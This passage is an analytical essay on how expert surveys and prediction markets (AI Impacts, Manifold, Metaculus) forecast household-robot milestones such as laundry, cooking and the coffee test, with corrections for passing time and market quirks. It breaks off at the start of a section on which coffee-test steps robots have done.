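Averaging respondents' probability curves gives a different result from averaging their dates. Suppose three respondents put the 50 percent point at 4, 6 and 40 years. Those dates average nearly 17 years. But at year 6 the three curves might stand at 75, 50 and 0 percent, for an average of 42 percent, so the average would reach 50 percent soon after year 6. One very late forecast therefore delays the group's estimate only a little.

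The method also can't produce a date in the past, since every curve starts on the day of the survey. The date predicted for laundry in 2016 had already passed when the 2022 survey opened, so the new date had to be later, whatever respondents thought of recent progress. Grace and colleagues report that the predicted dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016. This effect probably explains some of those shifts, and the rest reflect disappointment with recent progress.

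### Physical tasks between 2022 and 2023

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted dates for the 32 tasks included in both moved earlier by an average of 1.0 year. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

The best published numbers for individual tasks come from a statistical test that Grace and colleagues ran on the fixed-probabilities answers. The test trims the most extreme responses and compares the two surveys' average 50 percent answers. Respondents answered in years from the day of the survey, so the test presumably compares waits rather than calendar dates. The surveys were about 14 months apart, so a wait had to shrink by roughly 1.2 years for the predicted date to stay the same. The last column of the table corrects for this.

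| Task | Change in average wait | Confidence interval | Implied change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 0.7 years shorter | 3.4 longer to 4.7 shorter | About half a year later |
| LEGO | 0.4 years longer | 2.6 longer to 1.7 shorter | About a year and a half later |
| Race | 3.5 years shorter | 0.3 to 6.8 shorter | Over two years earlier |
| Average of all 32 tasks | 1.6 years shorter | – | About half a year earlier |

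The expected wait fell by an average of 1.3 years for the three physical tasks, slightly less than the 1.7 years for the other 29. Nearly all of that drop came from the race, which had the third-largest drop of any task. The wait for the two tasks that need hands, LEGO and laundry, did not get shorter. The paper's chart, which uses both versions of the question and ranks tasks by how much earlier their forecast dates became, shows the same pattern, with LEGO and laundry near the bottom and the race in the top third.

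These figures are noisy. The interval for laundry is wide enough to be consistent with a three-year shift in the date, and even the interval for the race includes 1.2 years, the value that would mean no change. It is safer to conclude that researchers did not become much more optimistic about robot hands than that they became more pessimistic.

The larger pool of respondents in 2023 is unlikely to be the reason. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with the newcomers, and the two groups' forecast dates for each of the three physical tasks differed by at most three months.

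### RT-2 or ChatGPT

Respondents to the 2023 survey could have known about RT-2 and Open X-Embodiment, but not later releases. Most invitations went out on 15 October and the survey closed on 24 October, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Respondents therefore had less than three months to learn about RT-2 and about two weeks for Open X-Embodiment.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the two surveys. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues describe the year before the 2023 survey as eventful. The products they name are ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard, Bing's chatbot and the first two versions of Claude, none of which is a robot model.

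Progress in chatbots also fits the pattern of changes better than progress in robots does. The average wait fell most for writing a bestselling novel or story (6.1 years), followed by answering questions that have no definite answer (5.0 years). If RT-2 had changed many researchers' minds, the forecasts for laundry and LEGO should have been among those that changed most.

VLA models are unlikely to explain the change in forecasts for the race. RT-2 controlled a single arm and gripper and did not address running on two legs. Respondents may have been impressed by other work on walking robots or become more optimistic about AI in general.

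In one result that points the other way, the average predicted wait until AI could fully replace surgeons, whose work takes great manual skill, fell by 5.9 years. But the predicted wait until AI could replace AI researchers, whose work takes no manual skill, fell by 21.8 years, and a general rise in optimism would explain both drops.

The RT-2 paper gave respondents little reason to predict an earlier date for laundry, even if they had read it closely. The model's gains were in recognition, and it did badly at folding a towel. The lack of change in the laundry forecast therefore looks about right given what robots had been measured to do by October 2023, and the big mistake was in the 2016 forecast.

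### How much the wording matters

Which of the two versions of the question respondents get can affect their forecasts more than a year of news does. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers for each version separately. The median respondent gave laundry folding within 10 years a 90 percent chance in the fixed-probabilities version and a 55 percent chance in the fixed-years version. For the race, the figures were 50 and 30 percent.

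LEGO was an exception, with 50 percent in the first group and 57.5 percent in the second. Only about 30 people answered for each physical task in 2016, split between the two versions, so some of these gaps are chance. But the fixed-years version has led to later dates overall in every published round. In 2023, the predicted wait for "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 34 years with the fixed-years version and 17 with the other.

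AI Impacts used both versions in every round and weighted them equally, so the effect should mostly cancel out in comparisons between rounds, but it still affects each individual date. There is no good evidence about which version is more accurate, and a headline such as "laundry by 2022" combines quite different answers from two groups.

Answers also differed depending on whether the survey asked about tasks or occupations. In 2023 respondents gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. A separate group, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. One possibility they raise, from trying out the questions on people, is that respondents think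 of physical manipulation when considering occupations but not tasks. If that is right, the much-quoted 13-year drop may have little to do with robots.

Some respondents also struggled with the format. In 2023 the team discarded answers from 206 people who rated a task less likely to be feasible by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

### Machine learning researchers and roboticists

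None of the six venues in the 2023 survey specialises in robotics. The survey assigns tasks at random, so a researcher in image compression or optimisation theory may have to estimate when a robot will wire a house. In 2016, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their respondents represented machine learning rather than AI as a whole, and suggested surveying roboticists too.

Grace and colleagues found some reassurance in a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which put an almost identical question about high-level machine intelligence to a wider range of experts. Walsh's roboticists gave a median date of 2065 and the other AI experts 2061, compared with 2057 for the machine learning researchers. These differences are small for such a distant event, but Grace and colleagues note that the groups could still disagree on other topics. Laundry is probably one of them, because roboticists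 know how often a gripper drops a sleeve, while other researchers may be judging by videos.

Industry researchers were also underrepresented. Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of people who had and had not replied in 2023, and found that industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Companies built most of the VLAs, so the survey probably underrepresented the people who knew them best. But those people also have products to sell, so including more of them might not have improved the forecasts.

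Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gives the researchers' milestone forecasts, which were mostly about software, a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25, slightly worse than the researchers.

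### After October 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 its founder, Katja Grace, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", but no estimates for the physical tasks appear to have been published since. They would be the first in the series from respondents who had a full year to consider RT-2, though the survey came before most of the stronger models.

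Other surveys of AI researchers don't fill the gap. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2019, well before VLAs existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a more promising design because it surveys the same experts repeatedly, which avoids the problem of changing respondents. But it could show the effect of VLAs only by repeating questions about housework or other manual jobs, since the AI Impacts results suggest that forecasts about AI in general can shift by many years while forecasts about folding clothes stay the same.

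## The market on a reliable household robot before 2030

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett created the Manifold market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* on whether such a robot will exist before 1 January 2030. Its resolution criteria include a maximum failure rate, a reliability standard that the AI Impacts survey lacks. The price fell from 67 percent in January 2025 to 49 percent in December, although companies released several new robot models that year.

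### What the robot has to do

For the market to resolve "yes", somebody must have credibly documented a robot that meets all of these conditions:

- It works by itself in a variety of homes, avoids furniture and pets, copes with different floors and "multi-level spaces", and handles fragile objects safely.
- It does at least five complete chores from a list that covers cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, indoor plants and pet care.
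- It adapts to a household's routines, follows specific instructions, and responds to both spoken and unspoken cues.
- Its results are at least as good as most people's, and it takes no more than five times as long as the average person.
- It recognises dangers such as fire risks, and when given full instructions it fails no more than 5 percent of the time on average. A failure is any error that a person would have to fix.

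There must also be independent reviews, testimonials or good case studies from real homes that show satisfied users. Barnett decides the outcome and may consult experts first.

The 5 percent limit is stricter than it looks because it applies to a whole chore. The criteria divide laundry into sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting away. If failures at the six stages are independent, the robot must complete each stage more than 99 percent of the time. Dropping a sock doesn't count against the robot if it picks the sock up again, but leaving it for the owner does. Epoch AI also found that robots are less reliable in homes and on multi-step jobs.

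Other conditions are lenient. There is no price cap, and one trader pointed out that a single robot would be enough, even if it needed a huge amount of computing power. Some traders thought the word "users" implied a robot people could buy or lease. Others replied that anyone outside the developer could be a user.

The number of chores required is more ambiguous than the failure rate. If a "complete chore" means a whole group on the list, the robot can skip only one of the six, so a robot that can't cook must be able to repot plants and groom pets. If each item counts separately, vacuuming, sweeping, mopping, dusting and tidying are enough to make five. The criteria require a "comprehensive range", which favours the stricter reading. Still, traders with the same expectations about robots could give very different probabilities depending on how they read this sentence.

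### The price and the model releases

The price history here comes from saved copies of the market's page, so the dates are approximate. The earliest evidence is in the traders' comments, one of which was written with "a bit over 7 years" to go and so probably dates from late 2022, before RT-2. Someone replied that most people were betting "no" and that a single user was largely responsible for the price.

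In August 2024 a trader bought 1,000 mana (Manifold's play money) of "yes" shares, citing the announcement of Figure's second humanoid, Figure 02. According to Manifold comments from some months later, the price had risen from about 40 percent in August to 60 percent. Between those dates, another trader complained that it was stuck near 50 percent.

| Approximate date | Price | People who had traded | Mana traded so far | Releases since the row above |
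|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | About 40% | – | – | Figure 02 |
| January 2025 | 67% | 560 | 260,000 | π0 |
| July 2025 | 52% | 599 | 390,000 | Helix, Gemini Robotics, π0.5 |
| November 2025 | 53% | 636 | 540,000 | Gemini Robotics 1.5, Figure 03 |
| December 2025 | 49% | 640 | 540,000 | π∗0.6, possibly just before the November copy |

The biggest rise came in the months around the release of π0, but π0 may not have caused it. The comments mention Figure and the humanoid maker 1X, and one mentions OpenAI's language model o1-preview, but none names RT-2, π0 or Gemini Robotics. The traders who explained their bets seem to have paid more attention to humanoid companies' videos than to papers about VLAs.

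### Correcting for the time left

A simple way to work out how far the price should drift down as the deadline nears is to assume that the robot is equally likely to arrive at any moment. If it arrives at a constant yearly rate $\lambda$, the chance that it still doesn't exist after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the chance that it has arrived is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = -\frac{\ln(1-P)}{t}$$

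In January 2025, with five years left, the price was 67 percent, which implies a rate of about 0.22 per year. At that rate, the price should have fallen to about 59 percent by December, with four years left. It fell to 49 percent instead, which implies a rate of about 0.17. The passage of time therefore accounts for about 8 of the 18 points lost, and traders had also become more pessimistic.

| Approximate date | Years left | Price | Expected from January 2025 | Implied yearly rate |
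|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 5.4 | About 40% | – | 0.09 |
| January 2025 | 5.0 | 67% | 67% | 0.22 |
| July 2025 | 4.5 | 52% | 63% | 0.16 |
| November 2025 | 4.1 | 53% | 60% | 0.18 |
| December 2025 | 4.0 | 49% | 59% | 0.17 |

The implied rate fell between January and July and then barely moved. Applied to July's price, the correction gives 48 percent for December, one point below the actual figure. So traders lost confidence in the first half of the year, when Figure released Helix, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence released π0.5.

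The result also depends on the starting point. If the rate had stayed at its August 2024 level, the price would have fallen to about 31 percent by December 2025. Even starting from 50 percent in the autumn of 2024, it would have fallen to about 41 percent. Traders were therefore more pessimistic at the end of 2025 than in January, but more optimistic than in the summer of 2024. They seem to have partly corrected the January peak.

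### Why a constant rate is a poor model

A constant rate suits events that come without warning, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. Before a robot can meet these criteria, though, its developer has to get several chores working, put the robot in real homes and wait for independent reviews. A rate of 0.22 would mean a 20 percent chance of the robot arriving during 2025, but in January 2025 the chance of all that happening within a year was surely much smaller than the chance of it happening in 2029. One trader did give even odds that the robot would arrive "next year", in a comment that probably dates from late 2024 because it mentions o1-preview.

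This makes the fall in price more striking. If traders thought that the robot couldn't arrive before 2027 and that the rate would be constant after that, a year without the robot would have given them no new information, and the price should still have been 67 percent in December 2025. All 18 points of the fall would then count as pessimism, compared with 10 under a rate that was constant throughout.

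Traders also learn from intermediate milestones. If they had expected some robot to be doing one complete chore unaided in customers' homes by the end of 2025, its absence was a reason to lower their estimate of the chance of a reliable household robot before 2030. A forecast based on a constant rate leaves out these milestones, so it would be the same after a year of near misses as after a year of no progress.

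The price can also fall while robots improve, because it already includes the progress that traders expect. A new model should raise the price only if it is better than traders expected. The price would have stayed at 67 percent until December only if the news had raised the implied rate from 0.22 to about 0.28.

### Strict readings and longer AI timelines

Traders might have started to read the criteria more strictly over time, rather than become more pessimistic about robots, though the text is word for word the same in the saved copies from January to December. When Figure presented its third humanoid, Figure 03, in October 2025, one trader wrote that the robot had "almost all the proficiencies now". Others replied that the company could have chosen the tasks, trained for them and filmed several takes. They said a polished video is weak evidence of reliability in the real world, and one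 asked whether anybody would trust the robot with an iron.

These replies distinguish the range of tasks a robot can do from how reliably it works once deployed, but some traders had already read the question strictly. In older comments on Manifold, traders argued about whether the robot must climb stairs, and one concluded that Barnett intended "a very high bar". Stricter reading is therefore a weak explanation for a fall that happened mostly in early 2025.

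A ruling on another market may help explain why the price of Barnett's market didn't rise when orders opened for a household humanoid. In October 2025 the creator of Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots* ruled that 1X's Neo did not qualify because it was mostly remote-controlled. Barnett's market also requires the robot to work autonomously, so traders had reason to expect a similar ruling there.

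Late in 2025, a trader asked why the price hadn't risen over the past year and was told that "timelines have extended in general". The median community prediction on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives this some support. It was April 2030 in February 2025 and, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, April 2033 a year later. If traders believed that better general AI would lead to better robots, they could have become more pessimistic about household robots without learning anything new about robotics.

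If traders lowered their estimates for robots because they thought AI was slowing down, they had a bad reason, and part of the fall may have been a mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that most people had expected too little. Those forecasts were about AI in general, though, and robots may have progressed more slowly than software.

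### Few traders and play money

By December 2025, 640 people had traded in the market, but a few large orders could hold the price in place. One trader had placed a limit order, a standing offer to buy at a chosen price, to spend 10,000 mana on "yes" shares at 46 percent. The price could not fall below 46 until other traders had used up that offer. Earlier in the year, another trader had offered 5,000 mana for "no" shares at 55 percent. Similar orders on both sides in 2024 probably help explain why the price stayed near 50 for so long. A steady price may therefore reflect a few people's orders rather than a steady opinion among hundreds.

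Running out of play money has a similar effect. One trader remained "quite confident" but had no mana left. The trader with the offer at 46 percent would have bought up to 70 percent with unlimited funds. People with more mana have more influence on the market price, and they may be better forecasters in general but don't necessarily know anything about robots.

The long wait also gives traders less reason to correct errors. Suppose the true probability in December 2025 was 59 percent and a trader knew it. Buying "yes" at 49 would have an expected return of about 20 percent over four years, or just under 5 percent a year. The trader could probably earn more by betting the same mana on several short markets. A participant in a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who appears to have worked at Manifold, acknowledged this problem with long markets and suggested loans as a possible remedy.

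Manifold says in a note on *Robot Childcare by end of 2030?* that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. But that average covers many markets and doesn't show how accurate one price is four years before the deadline. The 4-point drop between November and December 2025 deserves particularly little weight, because only four new people had traded and the total amount traded, to the nearest 10,000 mana, was still 540,000.

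For these reasons, the 10 points of extra pessimism are suggestive but not conclusive. The fall was probably not all noise, since traders exchanged about 280,000 mana during 2025 and the price was well below its January level in all three later copies. But one or two wealthy traders could have caused much of it.

### What a price can reveal about a release

The best way to measure the effect of a release is to compare the price just before the announcement with the price a few days later. At a rate of 0.22 and with five years left, the passage of a week should lower the price by only about 0.14 points, so a jump of several points would need another explanation. The release would be the most likely one if several large traders bought at about the same time and mentioned it.

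The saved prices are too far apart to separate the effects of individual models. Three major VLAs and a great deal of other AI news came out between the January and July copies, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the 15-point fall. The prices also can't show how traders reacted to RT-2, because the earliest is from August 2024, about a year after that model's release.

Even closely spaced prices would be an imperfect measure of a release's effect. Companies often hint at a new model before they announce it, and traders who act on the hint move the price early. Traders may also overreact and reverse within days, so the measured change depends on the period it covers. A release can also matter without moving the price if it confirms what traders already expected.

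The comments give a rough indication of how traders responded to new robots. One trader spent 1,000 mana after the Figure 02 announcement, while Manifold shows a purchase of only 5 mana beside the enthusiastic comment about Figure 03. These purchases are the clearest links between a release and a bet in the surviving comments, but they don't show how other traders responded.

### The Metaculus question on the same event

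Metaculus users were much less optimistic about this robot than Manifold traders were. Their question, which has no deadline, is when a reliable and general household robot will be developed. In October or November 2025, the median date from 53 forecasters was August 2032, and the middle half of the community's probability ran from April 2029 to June 2038. The median appeared in a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), a question about changing nappies.

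The forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of the robot arriving by April 2029 and a 50 percent chance by August 2032. A straight line between those points gives about 30 percent by the start of 2030, compared with 53 percent on Manifold.

The two groups were judging much the same event, so a gap of over 20 points shows that such forecasts are very uncertain. Differences in participation may explain some of the gap. Only 53 people had answered on Metaculus, and large standing orders on Manifold were holding its price near 50. The Metaculus figure seems easier to defend, because four years is a short time for robots to progress to five chores. In late 2025, no robot had been shown, with independent confirmation, doing even one of the listed chores in homes from start to finish at the required standard.

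The Metaculus dates also imply a yearly rate that rises from about 0.08 before April 2029 to about 0.12 afterward, which may be more realistic than a constant rate. The forecasters thus expected the robot to become more likely to arrive as the technology matured.

Forecasts of a date need their own correction for passing time, because the median should drift later as the earliest dates pass without the robot appearing. If the forecasters had learned nothing new in the following year, their median would have moved from August 2032 to about spring 2033, so a median still at August 2032 in late 2026 would mean they had become slightly more optimistic.

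### Reading a price in December 2026

The latest saved Manifold price is a year old and predates π0.7 and both of Google DeepMind's 2026 releases. If traders had learned nothing since then and assumed a constant yearly chance of a reliable household robot arriving, the price would have fallen from 49 to about 40 percent by December 2026, because less time remains. If the price were still 49 percent today, traders would be as optimistic as they were at the peak in January 2025.

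Opinion about robots appears to have improved. The probability on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, which asks about a robot priced under $20,000, rose from 45 percent in autumn 2025 to 74 percent in July 2026, though a robot at that price may not be reliable. In October, Fox (2026) described a model from Figure that lets humanoids use their skills in unfamiliar homes, in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) argued in November that humanoids would arrive sooner than people think, perhaps in homes first.

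The news about reliability was less encouraging. A February 2026 headline collected in Fortune's *Home robots* was about a $20,000 humanoid that could unload a dishwasher and water plants but still needed help. In August the head of a company known for its backflipping robots said that the field was years from its "ChatGPT moment". Barnett's criteria don't count a chore that the robot can finish only with help, so a trader should raise the price in response to these developments only if they make it more likely that robots will work unaided in homes before 2030.

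## Metaculus questions on cooking, cheap general-purpose robots and assembly

Metaculus forecasters raised the chance of a $20,000 robot to 74 percent, but they were not necessarily predicting one that does housework well. The question's title requires a low price and the ability to learn new tasks from video, and includes no success rate. Forecasts on several Metaculus questions that require dependable work had barely moved, or had moved later. The dates and the small number of forecasters make it hard to establish whether forecasters now expect robots to become cheap sooner but not reliable sooner.

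### A cook that may spoil one dish in a hundred

The strictest standard is in a question by the creator of the household-robot market, Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. Manifold hosts a play-money version that repeats the criteria. Before 2030, a robot must:

- cook in at least three ordinary kitchens that were not in its training, after at most a week of learning where things are and how to use them;
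- prepare at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook, each with three or more ingredients and some real preparation;
- fail with no more than 1 percent of dishes, where a failure is anything that prevents the intended edible dish;
- take no more than 130 percent of a professional cook's average time.

A credible public demonstration is enough to resolve the question, so the robot doesn't have to be on sale or in use in homes. The speed requirement alone would exclude the household robots that Epoch AI reviewed in February 2026, which typically took three to ten times as long as a person.

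The 1 percent limit is harder to interpret. If the robot cooks each of the twenty dishes once, a single failure gives a 5 percent failure rate, so it cannot fail any of them. But a robot with a true failure rate of 5 percent would have a 36 percent chance of cooking all twenty without a failure. It would take about 300 dishes in a row without a failure to be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 1 percent. The criteria don't say how many attempts the demonstration must include, and Metaculus administrators have discretion over the result. Two forecasters who agree about robots could therefore disagree about this question because one expects the administrators to accept a short demonstration.

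The community prediction was 27 percent in October 2024, with 296 forecasters, and 26 percent in December, with 308. Physical Intelligence released π0 on October 31, with no visible effect on the forecast. According to Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts in December ranged from 12 to 54 percent, a far wider spread than the one-point change in the community prediction.

A copy of the Metaculus page from the summer of 2025 shows 26 percent. This probably isn't a new forecast, because the page lists only 302 forecasters, which is between the October and December counts. The Manifold version gives a little evidence for 2025. Its probability was 28 percent in May, with 11 traders, and 24 percent in September, with 12. Passing time would explain nearly half of that drop, and one trader could have caused the rest.

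Forecasters had little reason to raise the estimate, since Epoch AI still put cooking at the early research stage in February 2026. Given that evidence, a one-in-four chance of near-perfect cooking before 2030 looks high unless the administrators judge leniently.

### The jump in the $20,000 question

One Metaculus question is whether a general-purpose robot that costs under $20,000 and learns from video will be on the market before 2030. The probability was 48 percent in September 2025 (52 forecasters), about 42 percent in October (70), 45 percent later that autumn (72) and 74 percent by July 2026 (112). The passage of time alone should have lowered the 45 percent to about 39 percent by July, so the real rise in optimism was closer to 35 points than 29.

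New participants could account for much of the rise. The community prediction is a median, and at least 40 people joined the original 72 between autumn and July. If every forecast counted equally and none of the original group changed their minds, the median would still reach 74 percent if 40 newcomers and 16 of the original group were above that level. That case is extreme, but recent forecasts get extra weight, which makes it easier for newcomers to move the median. The rise is large enough to matter, but it doesn't show that the typical forecaster from 2025 became 29 points more confident.

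The rise seems reasonable given what the question's title requires. Some robots already cost less than $20,000, and 1X offers its humanoid, Neo, for $20,000, so a small discount would bring it under the limit. It is less clear whether such a robot counts as general-purpose and can learn from video. A robot that learns a task from a video and succeeds half the time might well qualify.

### Nappies, LEGO and computers

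The Metaculus question *When will there be a robot available for sale* is about a robot that can "reliably and safely" change a baby's nappy unassisted. In December 2024, 17 forecasters gave a median of June 2040, and the middle half of their probability ran from May 2033 to December 2060. By autumn 2025, the median was July 2041, with 18 forecasters. If the probability in the 2024 forecast was spread evenly between its three dates, ten months without such a robot would alone push the median back by about a year. That accounts for nearly all of the change, so the forecasters had probably not become more pessimistic.

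Metaculus' LEGO question, *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?*, has far more forecasters. In December 2024, its 214 forecasters gave a median of September 2026. By autumn 2025, it had 219 forecasters and the median was the end of March 2027. But both times, a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. The more likely explanation is that many forecasters had not updated their forecasts for a long time, though some may have thought a robot had already qualified and the question had not been resolved.

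Removing the probability on past dates and again spreading the rest evenly between the published points puts both medians at roughly the end of 2028, which eliminates the apparent six-month delay.

LEGO robots did improve in that period. In September 2025 the robotics company Generalist described a test in which a robot copies a small LEGO structure built by a person, using a single network that turns camera images into movements. Generalist's *The Robots Build Now, Too* says the task needs sub-millimetre precision and carefully timed presses. The median that autumn showed no sign that the demonstration had impressed forecasters, but only five people had joined the question since December, and the old forecasts would have hidden most changes of mind.

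Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* involves a harder assembly task and requires the robot to be on the market. In June 2026, after π0.7, the median forecast from 19 forecasters was 13 August 2030. There is no earlier value to compare, so we can't tell whether the forecast had changed.

In December 2026, a Metaculus question about general-purpose robots building a small house on their own had a median of August 2032 from 16 forecasters, according to *Questions by exmateriae*, the profile page of one of the site's expert forecasters. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, machine learning researchers had forecast about 2040 for the electrical wiring of a new home alone. The gap could mean that people became much more optimistic in three years, but it could equally come from the different wording or from which 16 people chose to answer.

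### Availability compared with performance

The table groups the questions by what they mostly demand, starting with price, production and sales. The numbers in brackets are forecasters.

| Question | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot under $20,000 before 2030 | 48%, September 2025 (52) | 74%, July 2026 (112) |
| Tesla makes 1,000 humanoids of one model before 2028 | 10%, June 2025 (151) | 18%, October 2025 (161) |
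| Humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | 4.7 million, November 2024 (17) | 3.47 million, October 2025 (23) |
| Competent cook before 2030 | 27%, October 2024 (296) | 26%, December 2024 (308) |
| Nappy-changing robot on sale | June 2040, December 2024 (17) | July 2041, autumn 2025 (18) |
| LEGO parity with a kindergartner | September 2026, December 2024 (214) | March 2027, autumn 2025 (219) |
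| Robot on the market that can build a computer | – | August 2030, June 2026 (19) |
| Robots that can build a small house | – | August 2032, December 2026 (16) |

The forecasts only partly follow the expected pattern. None of the performance questions shows a clear change after allowing for the passage of time and old forecasts. But the availability questions did not all become more optimistic. The sales estimate fell by about a quarter between two versions of Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), one that closed in November 2024 and one that was still open a year later. That fall is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In 2024, the middle half of their probability ran from 1.6 million to 11.3 million robots.

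The Tesla question is mainly about production, although Metaculus also requires that the robots walk, carry objects and work without direct human control. Its probability fell from 10 percent in June 2025 to 8 percent in September, then rose to 18 percent in October. Metaculus counted 161 forecasters in both September and October. Since a forecast can move 10 points in about a month without any increase in forecasters, it is hard to conclude much from a single large rise, even the one in the $20,000 question.

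The biggest problem is that the comparisons for cooking, nappies and LEGO end by autumn 2025, when the $20,000 question wasn't rising either. All of its rise came later. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about every kind of robot in 2026, including reliable ones. Ruling that out would require a 2026 value for at least one of the performance questions that already had an earlier value, ideally the cooking question because it has the most forecasters and an explicit failure limit.

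The two groups also overlap, because the nappy-changing robot has to be on sale as well as reliable, and the cheap robot has to be able to learn. Sales also depend on factory output, and Epoch AI points out in *How fast could robot production scale up* (April 2026) that production would lag behind even a sudden jump in capabilities. A forecaster could therefore expect much more skilful robots and still lower the sales estimate.

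In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of questions and that their resolution criteria cause constant trouble. One example is Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?*, which stood at 40 percent in November 2025. Its title sets a deadline before 2030, but its text refers to what robots can do in December 2030, almost a year later.

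Alexander also reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. They could answer three versions of the cook question on the same day, with failure limits of 1, 5 and 20 percent, and answer them again after each new robot model. This would isolate the effect of the reliability requirement far better than comparing forecasts about nappies with forecasts about prices, though it would measure the opinions of AI systems rather than people.

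### The reasons forecasters list

Metaculus pages can include "key factors", which are short reasons or news items labeled with the direction each should move the forecast. Unlike the surviving comments on the household-robot market, these lists mention VLAs. The announcement of π0.7 appears on both the $20,000 question and the computer-building question as a reason for more optimism.

The computer-building page lists three factors that should bring the date forward: π0.7, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, and the standard parts and steps involved in assembling a computer. It lists one that should delay it, the need to handle several components at once with millimetre precision. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is a planning model, so it helps more with ordering the steps than with seating a processor without bending a pin. π0.7 is more relevant to the movements, but it mainly combined existing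 skills and still needed coaching on an unfamiliar task. Both releases give more reason to expect robots to attempt the job sooner than to complete it reliably.

Metaculus lists 14 factors for the $20,000 question. Four are about low prices or Chinese support for robot manufacturing, and four are about progress in robot learning, including π0.7. The rest include the 1X Neo prototype, labour shortages in ageing Asian countries and uncertainty about the resolution criteria. The only factor labelled as lowering the probability is that robots still need teleoperation to learn complex tasks. VLAs probably contributed to the forecast's rise, but falling prices were at least as prominent in the list and could have raised the forecast even if robots had not become more skilful.

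The lists don't show how much any factor changed anyone's forecast, or whether the people who moved the median had read it. Some labels also look wrong. On the $20,000 question, delays from actuator reliability and safety certification appear as a reason to expect the robot sooner.

### Why the general-AI question doesn't help

Many more forecasters answer Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which requires a single AI system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions, among other criteria. In March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the median forecast was September 2032, with about 1,800 forecasters. By December it was April 2030, with about 1,900.

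That shift of nearly two and a half years may have nothing to do with robots, because the same system must also pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges ask difficult questions to try to unmask it as a computer, and score at least 90 percent on a broad set of exam questions, among other things. The question resolves only when the last condition is met:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{assembly}},\, T_{\text{other}})$$

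Suppose one forecaster expects the assembly in 2034 and everything else by 2030. Progress in robotics would bring that person's date forward, but a better chatbot would not. Someone who expects the assembly in 2029 and the Turing test in 2033 would instead choose an earlier date because of a better chatbot. The median combines both kinds of forecaster without distinguishing them. The key factors don't distinguish them either, since they concern funding, regulation, chips and a possible war over Taiwan, not robots.

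Readers could infer little about reliability even from a forecast for the assembly condition alone, because one successful demonstration satisfies the condition. A robot that failed nine times and built the Ferrari on the tenth attempt would still qualify.

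## The coffee test

The coffee test requires a robot to go into a house it has never seen, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A robot could pass with one good attempt. The test began as an example of something robots would never do. People now often cite it as a test of general intelligence in machines, because most adults could do it in a stranger's home without instructions.

### From a prediction to a test

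Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, made the original remark to the Brazilian technology magazine IDG Now. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?*, a blog post from 23 July 2007, quotes the interview and calls it recent. Wozniak said that intelligent machines were coming, but very slowly. He thought each robot would do one thing well, but said "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never."

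He reasoned that a person spends 10 or 20 years learning everything that goes into the task, including walking to the house, opening the door properly, going the wrong way and turning back, finding the kitchen, and spotting what might be a coffee machine. He said nobody could program all this, so a robot would have to learn it by watching people. This was nearly right, since VLAs learn mostly from recordings of people doing the task.

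The blogger replied that people find the kitchen in a strange house within seconds, and that most of those 20 years are spent learning basic skills such as walking. Engineers could build such skills into a machine, so it wouldn't have to learn them as a child does. This is a fair objection to "never", but it also weakens the task as a test of intelligence. If engineers can prepare a robot only to make coffee, we learn little from a pass about what else it could do.

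Wozniak later came round to the idea. He told Computerworld that if he were young again he would go into robotics and design a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house. According to Assembly Magazine, he also challenged inventors to build one that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup. In a 2012 AI Magazine article, Sam Adams, Ben Goertzel and other researchers included a "Wozniak test" among several scenarios for measuring progress towards human-level AI.

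Wozniak's 2007 remark did not specify a time limit, a pass mark or how many houses the robot must visit, though forecasting sites now often credit him with proposing a benchmark. Later writers had to supply these rules, and they chose very different ones.

### Which steps robots have done

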